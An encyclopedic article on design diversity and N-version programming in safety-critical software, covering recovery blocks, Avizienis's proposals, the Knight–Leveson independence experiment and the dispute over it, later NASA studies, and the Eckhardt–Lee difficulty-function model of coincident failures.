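# Design diversity and N-version programming as substitutes for verified correctness

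## Design faults and the proposal to run several programs, to 1984

Design diversity is the use of differently built programs or systems for the same job, so that one design mistake does not make them all fail. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. Several teams separately write a program for the same task, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter (a small program or circuit) compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. Engineers proposed such schemes in the 1970s for uses like flight control and reactor shutdown, where a failure can kill people and nobody could show that a program of realistic size was free of mistakes. They hoped that running three ordinary programs together would justify a level of trust that nobody could justify for one. From 1985, experiments cast doubt on the underlying assumption that separately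 written programs fail independently. Since 2024, researchers have examined whether this assumption holds for programs written by AI.

The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834 that "separate and independent computers", meaning people, repeat the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Charles Babbage wrote in 1837 that one could arrange a complicated formula in two distinct ways and make a set of cards for each. If the results agreed, he thought, one could be "quite secure" of them.

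### Why three copies are not enough

Engineers have defended computers against physical faults since the 1940s, usually by adding spare hardware. In triple modular redundancy, three identical units do the same work and a voter takes the majority result. If a chip in one unit burns out, the other two outvote it. The method works because wear, heat and radiation usually cause faults in one unit at a time.

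A design fault is a mistake in the design or program, so every copy contains it. Suppose a programmer forgot that an altitude can be below sea level. Three identical computers that receive the same negative altitude will execute the same faulty line and produce the same wrong answer, so the voter detects no disagreement. Avizienis says that copying software copies its dormant faults, which is why he wanted each program in the set to be developed separately.

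Hardware designs can fail in this way too. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode upset all three parts of a triply redundant system. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the source of several details below.

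Design faults are also harder to plan for. A broken component usually harms only itself and its neighbours, so an engineer may be able to list the consequences. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, Melliar-Smith (1983) observes that nobody can make such a list for design errors, because such an error shows that the designers did not understand their own design. He advised engineers to assume that the affected part could do anything, including produce plausible but misleading results. NASA had by then sponsored two computers, SIFT and FTMP, that were highly immune to component failures. Melliar-Smith concluded from them that engineers could solve the hardware problem and that the remaining design faults were becoming the limit on reliability.

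Testing can expose design faults, but it cannot show that none remain unless the program is small enough for someone to try every input. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Sampling gives much weaker assurance, because a program that fails on one input in a thousand still has a 37 per cent chance of passing a thousand random tests. Somebody must also notice when an output is wrong. Melliar-Smith reports that in many system failures, earlier test cases had already triggered the fault, but nobody had recognised the result as an error.

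The alternative is verified correctness, meaning a proof, or equally strong evidence, that the program meets its specification (the statement of what it must do) on every input. SIFT's designers took this approach in part, and their paper, *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, discusses a proof of the system's correctness. According to Melliar-Smith, verification by proof requires a correct specification, an accurate description of the controlled equipment, a programming language and computer that behave as described, and a sound proof that somebody can carry out. For most programs of the 1970s, nobody could carry out such a proof. Hecht (1979), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, writes that the limits of formal proof and exhaustive testing led researchers to programs that could keep working despite their own faults.

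### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, which began studying system reliability in 1970, produced the first of the two founding schemes, the recovery block. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, a reprint of his 1975 paper), Randell set out to cope with errors from "residual design inadequacies" as well as occasional hardware failures. A recovery block contains two or more alternates, which are different programs for the same task, and one acceptance test, which is a logical check on the result. The lecture slides *Backward error recovery* write a block with test T and alternates P and Q as "ensure T, by P, else by Q, else error".

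A recovery block runs as follows:

1. On entry, the computer starts to keep the old value of any outside variable that the block changes. The store for these values is the recovery cache.
2. The first alternate, P, runs.
3. The acceptance test T checks the result. If the result passes, the program leaves the block and carries on.
4. If the result fails the test, or if P crashes, the computer puts the old values back, so that no damage from P remains.
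5. The second alternate, Q, runs from the restored state and faces the same test.
6. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error. Blocks can sit inside other blocks, so an outer block may still have an alternate to try.

To take an easy case, P might be a fast, intricate routine for sorting a list and Q a slow, simple one. T could check that each item is no smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the items of the input. The scheme is attractive because checking is much easier than sorting. But if the designer leaves out the second check, a routine that loses an item and repeats its neighbour will pass. Randell left the rigour of the test to the designer. Melliar-Smith also allows some later alternates to give a less desirable but still acceptable result.

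An error that the acceptance test misses triggers no recovery. Melliar-Smith therefore requires the alternates to be independent of one another and of the test, and he calls this assumption the primary concern of the approach. Avizienis notes that the original formulation did not state this requirement explicitly.

Returning to an earlier state also causes problems when several processes exchange messages. If one process goes back, any process that has used its messages may have to go back too, which can force others back in turn. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper named this the domino effect, in which one error could leave a whole set of processes unable to recover. The 1975 paper proposed a solution called the "conversation", a recovery structure shared by a group of interacting processes.

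### N-version programming

In early 1975, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, began looking for a software counterpart to triple modular redundancy. He first called it redundant programming. When he and Liming Chen published on it in 1977, they called it N-version programming and defined it as the independent production of two or more functionally equivalent programs, called versions, from the same initial specification.

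The work starts with a specification, which Avizienis wanted to state completely what the program must do and as little as possible about how, because any hint about method makes the teams more likely to choose the same design. The specification also fixes the cross-check points, where each version must hand over named results for comparison. The teams then work without contact, using different algorithms, programming languages and tools where practical. In the fuller procedure that Avizienis described in 1990, a coordinating team answers all questions in writing and keeps the correspondence, so that if two versions turn out to share a fault, someone can search the record for a leak between the teams.

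Every version receives the same inputs. At each cross-check point the versions deliver their results, and the voter looks for a consensus and passes it on. A version that has gone wrong can be restored with a state taken from the others. But if most of the versions hold the same wrong state, this repair will replace a correct state with the wrong one. The system is also only as fast as its slowest version, since the voter has to wait for it.

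The two schemes differ most in how they check a result. An acceptance test is written for one task, and somebody has to work out what an acceptable answer looks like. A voter only compares results, so it can be built without that knowledge. Avizienis points out that the two models converge if the acceptance test is a second, independent computation of the answer.

A version fails when it does not do what the specification requires, whether it gives a wrong answer, answers too late or gives no answer. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, even if their faults and outputs differ. For example, if the right answer is 7 and three versions return 7, 9 and 12, two have failed coincidentally. The voter has no majority, so the system produces no answer even though one version was correct.

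### When correct versions disagree

Voting is simple when the outputs are whole numbers or words. But many control programs work with real numbers, which a computer rounds to a limited number of digits, so two correct versions can give different results if they do the same steps in a different order. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, a version that works from left to right gets 1.004, rounds it to 1.00, and ends at 1.00 again after the next addition. A version that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

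A voter that requires exact equality would report a failure here, so Avizienis's voting rules allow numerical results to differ within a set range. This lets the voter accept the sums, but it doesn't help with decisions that depend on them. If the specification says that a valve must open when the total exceeds 1.00, the first version leaves it shut and the second opens it. The voter then receives a "no" and a "yes", to which no numerical tolerance applies. Adding a tolerance to each version's own test only moves the threshold at which the versions can disagree.

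This happened in an early three-version trial at the Research Triangle Institute, where differences in machine precision made it look as if versions had failed, as Knight and Leveson report. For their own experiment, they gave every programmer the same function for comparing real numbers and told them to use it throughout. This was sensible, but it put identical code into every version, and a fault in shared code can make all of them fail. Another solution is to vote on the total before any version acts on it, then return the agreed figure to all of them. The specification must then prescribe which intermediate quantities each version calculates, which gives the teams less freedom to differ.

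### Majority vote or safe state

The number of versions a system needs depends on what it may do when they disagree. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep producing commands during flight. Two versions are not enough for that, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong without showing which version is right. With three, the system can continue by using the output on which two versions agree.

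Other systems have a safe state, so two versions are enough. A reactor can shut down, and a railway signal can turn red, which is what Swedish State Railways arranged to happen when its two programs disagreed. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can trigger the safe state alone, so the system misses a real emergency only if both channels miss it.

The price is false alarms. Each channel can also trigger a shutdown that nobody needed, and the pair passes on the mistakes of both. Suppose that each version misses one real emergency in a thousand and, when nothing is wrong, raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand. If the versions fail independently, the arrangements compare like this:

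| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a false alarm per check |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Majority of three | about 0.000003 | about 0.000003 |
| One out of two | 0.000001 | about 0.002 |

The pair is three times safer than the triple but nearly seven hundred times more likely to shut the plant down unnecessarily. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reaches the same factor of three by a different method. He compares the probability that a randomly chosen pair or triple contains too few fault-free versions to protect the system, and finds the risk up to three times lower for the pair. An operator may accept the extra shutdowns if they cost only money, but the choice is harder in plants where a sudden stop is itself a hazard.

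### The hoped-for gain

The figures for the majority of three assume that versions fail independently, so that one version's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If each version fails on a random input with probability p, two particular versions fail together with probability p². There are three possible pairs, so the chance that at least two of the three versions fail is about 3p². The exact value is 3p² − 2p³, because 3p² counts the case where all three fail three times instead of once. With p = 0.001, the result is about 0.000003, which is more than three hundred times lower than the failure probability of a single version. With five versions and a majority of three, the probability would be about 10p³, or one failure in a hundred million inputs.

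The gain depends heavily on how reliable each version is. At p = 0.1 the triple fails with probability 0.028, less than a fourfold improvement. At p = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and above that it makes failure more likely.

For good versions, assuming independence would greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails no more than once in a thousand random inputs takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing directly that a system fails no more than three times in a million takes about a million such tests. Someone entitled to assume independence could test three versions 3,000 times each, multiply the failure probabilities, and claim the second figure after 9,000 tests, relying on the assumption in place of the other 991,000.

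In 1977 Avizienis presented it only as the method's "fundamental conjecture" that "independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. This is weaker than the statistical independence that the calculation assumes. Even if shared faults are greatly reduced, those that remain can make the system much less reliable than calculated. Suppose that only one failure in a hundred comes from a misunderstanding that all three teams share. At p = 0.001 that adds 0.00001 to the chance that the system fails, more than three times the figure calculated under independence, and the improvement drops from over three hundred times to less than eighty. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later objected that nobody could test a phrase such as "low probability" in Avizienis's later statements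 of the conjecture, because he put no number on it. Statistical independence, which some practitioners did assume, can be tested.

In 1984, in a passage that Knight and Leveson quote, Avizienis suggested combining program versions that had not gone through verification and validation testing, the formal checking that normally precedes acceptance of critical software. He wrote that this way "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability". Because working out the right answer for each test case by hand is slow and expensive, other advocates proposed running two versions on many cases and accepting any output on which both agreed. Another suggestion was that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and that customers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

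People offered diversity as a substitute for verification in this sense, but not everyone who worked on fault tolerance saw it that way. Melliar-Smith, a developer of recovery blocks, thought that the highest reliability would come from combining testing, proof and fault tolerance, because each depends on some assumptions that the others do not. The only assumption all three share is that the specification is correct. If it is wrong, separate teams will build the same error into their programs, and the voter will accept the result. By 1990 Avizienis had conceded that very simple or very detailed specifications leave little room for diversity, and that extensive checking of a single version, or a proof, might suit them better.

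The evidence available by 1984 was inconclusive. For the 1978 study Chen collected 16 programs, kept four and added three by the authors. Groups of three from this set failed on about 10 per cent of the trials, but the study used only 32 test inputs and published no failure rate for single versions to compare with. John Kelly's experiment at UCLA produced 18 versions of an airport scheduling program from three specifications in different notations. Single versions failed on 27 per cent of the 100 test cases on average and groups of three on 20 per cent. If versions that poor had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 18 per cent, so the result is weak evidence either way, and Kelly may have picked the inputs for their difficulty. More worryingly, Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults, and a survey of redundant software in practical use in Europe reported common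 faults in about half of the systems. Two other experiments had assumed independence and counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they could not detect a mistake the two versions shared.

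## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it, 1985–1991

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test the assumption of independence. They suspected it was false because people working on the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary cases, even if they never meet. They presented their results at a conference in the summer of 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986.

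### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

The programmers were students in senior and graduate computer science classes, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem that came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It works in four steps:

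1. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius.
2. It combines the conditions in pairs, following a table in the input. For some pairs both conditions must hold, for others one is enough, and some pairs do not matter. The results fill a grid of 15 by 15 true-or-false values.
3. It reduces each row of the grid to a single value, which gives fifteen more results.
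4. It orders a launch only if all fifteen are true.

Each run therefore produces 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 results, and Knight and Leveson checked all of them.

The three-version trial at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem and exposed ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson used that experience to rewrite the specification before they gave it to the students. The revision makes it harder to blame shared mistakes on an unclear specification.

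The students knew the experiment's purpose and were told not to discuss the work with each other. They could consult any book, since two companies might also use the same textbook. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 testing and correcting it. Most had only a few months of paid programming experience, though two had more than five years.

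Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from every version and hidden some of the overlap they wanted to measure. The test was not severe, since a program that fails on seven inputs in ten thousand has an 87 per cent chance of passing it.

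Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. The oracle, the trusted program that supplied the right answers, was a twenty-eighth version from the Research Triangle Institute. It had already run on several million cases there, and a group at Virginia translated it into Pascal and reviewed the code. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's. This rule was strict, because a real system would use only the launch signal, and errors in the other results would not always have changed that signal. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of service, assuming something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes.

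### Good programs that failed together

The individual programs were reliable. Six of them never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under one in a hundred. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more versions failed together:

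| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some versions failed only on inputs where another version also failed. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.3. Version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on all of those.

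A voter cannot help much against overlaps like these. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 inputs, so a majority vote among versions 3, 8 and 20 would have failed at least 325 times, slightly more often than version 8 used on its own.

In their first analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved versions from both universities. This is evidence against the idea that students made the same mistakes because they had learned bad habits from the same teachers.

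### The test for independence

Even independent versions sometimes fail on the same input by chance. Knight and Leveson therefore had to show that 1,255 such inputs were more than chance would produce, given each version's individual failure rate.

Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the failure probabilities of the versions, which the experimenters estimated from the million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

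P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is a sum of 27 terms, one for each version, in which that version fails and the others do not. The remaining probability, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, belongs to coincident failures. Over n inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is nP. The actual number K will vary around this value, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of √(nP(1 − P)). The test statistic

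z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number from the expected one.

The published failure counts imply that independent versions would be expected to produce about 127 coincident failures (nP), with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many, and reported z = 100.51. They had set the limit for z at 2.33, which independent versions would exceed only once in a hundred such experiments. About 153 coincident failures would have been enough to exceed that limit.

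The test does not require the versions to be equally good, since each has its own failure probability. It also depends little on the oracle, because if all 28 programs shared an undetected fault, the true number of coincident failures would be even higher.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem that the students had programmed. For that problem, they rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level. They wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They claimed only that the reliability of N-version programming "may not be as high as theory predicts under the assumption of independence", not that the method does not work.

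They also made a recommendation, which exists in two wordings. In one text of the 1986 paper, they advise deferring the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until further evidence is available. In the version they quoted in 1990, this advice applies only if the system's reliability analysis assumed independent failures. The second wording is much milder because it does not apply to systems whose designers rely on other evidence.

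### What voting still gained

Voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a majority of three, according to a table that Knight and Leveson published in 1990. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives less rounded figures for the same experiment, which yield a factor of 19.

The gain would have been far larger if the versions had failed independently. If three versions each fail with probability 0.0007, the formula 3p² gives a probability of 0.0000015 that a majority will fail together. That is the maximum for this average failure probability, since versions of unequal reliability would give a lower figure. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have expected voting to reduce failures by a factor of at least 450, and would have underestimated the voting system's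 failure rate by a factor of about 25.

The 17-fold gain is also an average over all possible groups of three versions. A project that pays for three versions gets only one group, and nobody could have known before the million runs whether that group would be like versions 3, 8 and 20.

### The same mistake and different mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults confined to one version were mostly ordinary slips. In one program, a function returned no value on one of its paths, so the result was whatever was in that memory location. Another program used the y-coordinate of the wrong point and failed on 1,297 of a million inputs, although it had passed its acceptance test.

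The shared faults were more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact mathematics, but the cosine hardly changes near 0°. The cosines of 0° and 1° are 1 and about 0.9998, so a program that ignores differences beyond the third decimal place will treat these angles as equal. Knight and Leveson had given every student a comparison function that made this worse by limiting precision further. They blamed the fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not on the specification.

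Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Three points lie on a line when the angle measured at one of them is 0°, with the other two on the same side, or 180°, with that point in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because their other steps differed. Whenever the second version failed, the first did too.

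The number of shared faults is a poor predictor of the number of coincident failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four affected versions, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. They also found that versions with apparently unrelated errors repeatedly failed on the same inputs, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution at once.

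An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program must determine whether three points on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 10, fit inside a circle of radius 5.5. The right answer is yes, since a circle of radius 5 centred at position 5 contains them all. One programmer's code looks for a circle that passes through all three points, and returns no because none exists for points on a line. Another's places the centre at the average position, about 3.7, and returns no because the farthest point is 6.3 away. Both methods work for the corners of an equilateral triangle. The programmers made different mistakes, but both mistakes produce the same wrong answer for this unevenly spaced row of points, so the voter accepts it.

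Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a progress report for NASA, shows what such trouble spots look like. Paul Ammann and Knight took two faults from the 1986 programs and varied two input coordinates in small steps, holding the others fixed. In both cases the failures formed a solid patch, within which the program failed at every point they tried. The patches differed greatly in size. Steps of 0.2 were small enough to show the shape of one, while the other needed steps of 0.000001, on a scale from −40 to 40. Tests can easily miss a patch as small as the second. Two versions fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if the mistakes behind them are unrelated.

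In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a mathematical model in which inputs of unequal difficulty lead to such overlaps.

### Objections to the programmers and their methods

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, did not accept that the experiment counted against N-version programming, and argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Avizienis conjectured that his own procedure would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and in 1989 he wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. It quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations, and their tone is angry.

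The UCLA studies also used students, which weakens the objection to Knight and Leveson's use of them. Avizienis pointed out that his latest programmers had worked in pairs for twelve weeks of the summer on a full research assistant's salary, while Knight and Leveson's had worked alone on a class project. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or the season would make programmers less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They suggested that professionals might even resemble one another more than students do. They had no data for this, but in one case in their experiment, experience did not prevent correlated failures. An Irvine programmer with more than ten years of professional work had faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

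Joseph objected that the experimenters had required no development standards, which cast doubt on the quality of the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that not imposing one method on everybody did not mean that the students had used none. They had followed the definition of N-version programming that Avizienis gave in 1977 and 1985, and the practice in Chen's and Kelly's studies. Their programs were also far better than those in the earlier UCLA work. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in Kelly's experiment, although Kelly's inputs may have been harder.

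Avizienis also complained that the papers did not document rules of isolation or a protocol for communication. Knight and Leveson answered that their protocol was in the 1986 paper and was the same as UCLA's, except that some of the programmers lived 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other.

Avizienis objected to calling the study an experiment because, he said, nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published the specification and described each step. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus followed the same design with programs written by AI.

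### Would more testing have changed the result?

Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 cases completely unacceptable for life-critical software, and Kelly attributed the related faults to a lack of systematic testing. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs first and that very few programs failed the acceptance test. They described this test as "an experimental artifact", meant only to ensure that the programs were fit for the experiment. This fits poorly with their 1986 paper, where they had called it the equivalent of a very elaborate testing process for programs of this type.

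More testing would surely have removed some of the faults, as the critics said, since 200 random cases will usually miss a fault that causes 300 failures in a million inputs. But this would help their argument only if testing removed shared faults at least as well as other faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that led to correlated failures. They thought this plausible because programmers and test writers may overlook the same special cases.

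The data of Littlewood and colleagues bear on this question. They removed the worst of the 27 versions one by one, as a rough imitation of a better development process, and recalculated the failure rates each time:

| Worst versions removed | Average single version | Average majority of three | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000698 | 0.0000367 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.000191 | 0.0000258 | 7 |
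| 9 | 0.0000701 | 0.0000015 | 47 |
| 15 | 0.0000167 | 0.0000002 | 92 |

As the worst versions were removed, the gain from voting first fell and later rose, so voting sometimes helped more when the versions were better, but their failures did not become closer to independent. With all 27 versions, groups of three failed about 25 times more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Calculated the same way, the factor was above 200 with the four worst versions removed, and again with the fifteen worst removed. Groups of three stopped failing only when ten versions were left. By then, single versions failed on average fewer than seven times in a million inputs, too rarely for a million inputs to show much about whether their failures overlapped.

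Removing whole programs only imitates a better development process, which would find faults within programs and might catch a different mixture of them. Still, the data do not support the idea that higher quality alone would have produced independent failures. After examining the faults, Brilliant and colleagues likewise judged that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce the correlated ones.

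### What counts as a failure

Joseph also criticized the experiment's definition of failure. The experimenters counted a group of versions as failed when most of its members failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that the group gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar, since otherwise the voter outputs no result.

Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it produces no answer when it should. Otherwise a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it stop at once. They cited the standard definition of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, under which a failure is the inability to perform a required function. This seems right for an aircraft in flight. Joseph's distinction is more persuasive for a system with a safe state, where wrong answers may kill people if they are identical but only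 cost money if they differ.

The distinction made little practical difference for these programs, because each of the 241 results was true or false, so two versions that got the same result wrong also gave the same wrong value. Kelly objected that voting on all 241 together was too extreme, since two faulty versions could each be right where the other was wrong. Anne Margosis's 1988 thesis at Virginia therefore reported votes on each result separately, and according to Knight and Leveson the outcome was identical to the published one. Avizienis and Lyu had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the experiment used a single true-or-false value to represent 241 conditions. They were mistaken, because the voting had used all 241.

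### The UCLA/Honeywell study

The critics' main counter-evidence was a study that UCLA carried out with Honeywell in the late 1980s. Six two-person teams each wrote a flight-control program from the same specification, using a different language for each program. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and Avizienis and Lyu found only one identical pair among them. Tests after acceptance uncovered five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection revealed six others, all unrelated. Avizienis and Lyu saw "major disagreements" between these results and those from Virginia and Irvine.

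However, Avizienis and Lyu counted identical faults, while Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which versions failed together. As the cosine mistake and the invented circle example illustrate, the number of identical faults does not determine how many inputs make versions fail together. Knight and Leveson found no published failure rates for the six programs and no test of independence. Avizienis and Lyu simulated operation with 1,000 inputs, too few to measure failures as rare as those in the 1986 programs. The number of faults left after development was similar, at 1.8 per version in the six programs and about 1.7 in the 1986 programs.

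The figures also suggest that testing may leave shared faults behind. Identical faults made up 2 of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance and 2 of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the difference is in the direction Knight and Leveson expected.

The two sides also disagreed about which study had given diversity a better chance. Avizienis and Lyu called the 1986 problem small, with a six-page specification and programs as short as 327 lines, compared with 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines in their own study. Knight and Leveson answered that both were tiny by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized industrial program has 50,000 lines or more. Their specification was short because they had deliberately left out all advice about algorithms. The longer UCLA specification prescribed exact algorithms for basic operations and named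 intermediate values that every version had to compute for comparison. All versions also had to store the same variables so that a failed version could be restored from the others. After one disagreement between versions, the UCLA team added a rule that programmers should not introduce variables of their own.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were "for all practical purposes, identical", and that comparing such programs with each other will find few shared faults. This is a fair objection to comparison tests, since two programs with the same fault agree. It does not apply to the inspection, which found six unrelated faults without relying on comparing outputs. The UCLA/Honeywell study is therefore some evidence that identical mistakes can be uncommon under a strict process, but it does not show how often the versions would have failed together.

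### The NASA study of twenty versions

NASA sponsored a larger study that came closer to settling the matter. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, compared twenty versions of an aerospace program written by sixty programmers at four universities. The program handled inertial guidance, working out a vehicle's motion from onboard sensors. Knight and Kelly, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled that of the UCLA/Honeywell study, so the result is harder to dismiss as the product of a casual process.

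The versions ran on about 920,000 inputs each, and again the failures were not independent. In their 1990 table Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for groups of three, a gain of about 30. But this average combines very different situations, because the experimenters also simulated broken sensors. Littlewood and colleagues list the results for six conditions separately. The last column below is not theirs. It gives the highest failure rate that independence would allow, calculated from the first column:

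| Single version | Majority of three | Gain from voting | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2 | 0.000000004 |
| 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 5 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.000472 | 0.00014 | 3 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.006387 | 0.0001 | 64 | 0.00012 |
| 0.028928 | 0.0024 | 12 | 0.0025 |

In the four conditions where single versions were most reliable, voting reduced failures by a factor of only two to five, and groups of three failed 200 to 4,000 times more often than they could have if the versions failed independently. In the two worst conditions, voting helped much more, and the failure rates were close to the limit in the last column. The versions may still not have been independent there, because the limit assumes that they were equally reliable. If a few unreliable versions caused most of the failures, independence would predict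 a much lower rate.

The pattern is discouraging for critical systems, whose designers would start with good versions and hope for a large gain from voting. It also differs from the 1986 data, in which the gain rose once enough of the weaker versions were removed. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence between versions can grow or shrink as the versions improve, and they thought it very difficult, if possible at all, to predict which would happen in a particular project.

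## Why independently built versions fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 NASA report, Eckhardt and Lee attribute these shared failures to the way a program can be harder to get right for some inputs than for others. Even if two teams never communicate, their programs are both more likely to fail on the hard inputs, so they fail together more often than they would by chance.

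### The difficulty function

The difficulty function, θ(x), is the share of programs that would fail on input x if a very large number of teams wrote the same program from the same specification, all working in roughly the same way. It is 0 if every program handles x correctly and 1 if all of them fail. It is also the probability that a version drawn at random from this population fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors", and later writers renamed it the difficulty function.

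The population can be an imaginary one, made up of the programs that would result from repeating the same project many times. A company that commissions one version makes one draw from it. The difficulty of an input therefore depends on the development process as well as on the input, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

The model also needs to know how often each input occurs in use, since a hard input that never occurs does no harm. In what follows, E[ ] stands for an average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The main result then takes four steps:

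1. One version fails on input x with probability θ(x), so on a random input it fails with probability E[θ].
2. Two teams work separately. Once the input is fixed at x, neither team's result affects the other's, so both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. On a random input, both versions therefore fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, equals E[θ²] − E[θ]².

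Putting the last two steps together gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what an engineer would get by assuming independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately built versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and noted that anyone who uses the independence formula implicitly assumes equal difficulty.

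For example, suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1 per cent of inputs and 0 for the rest. One version then fails on a random input with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, whereas independence would give 0.000001. For a majority of three, the formula 3p² − 2p³ applies to each hard input separately. With p = 0.1 it gives 0.028, so the group fails on a random input with probability 0.00028, whereas independence would give 0.000003. Voting therefore makes the system less than four times as reliable as one version, while independence would make it more than three hundred times as reliable.

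A low average difficulty does not help, because the loss depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread. In every row of this table a single version fails with probability 0.001:

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Two versions fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
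| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.17% | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.00108 |
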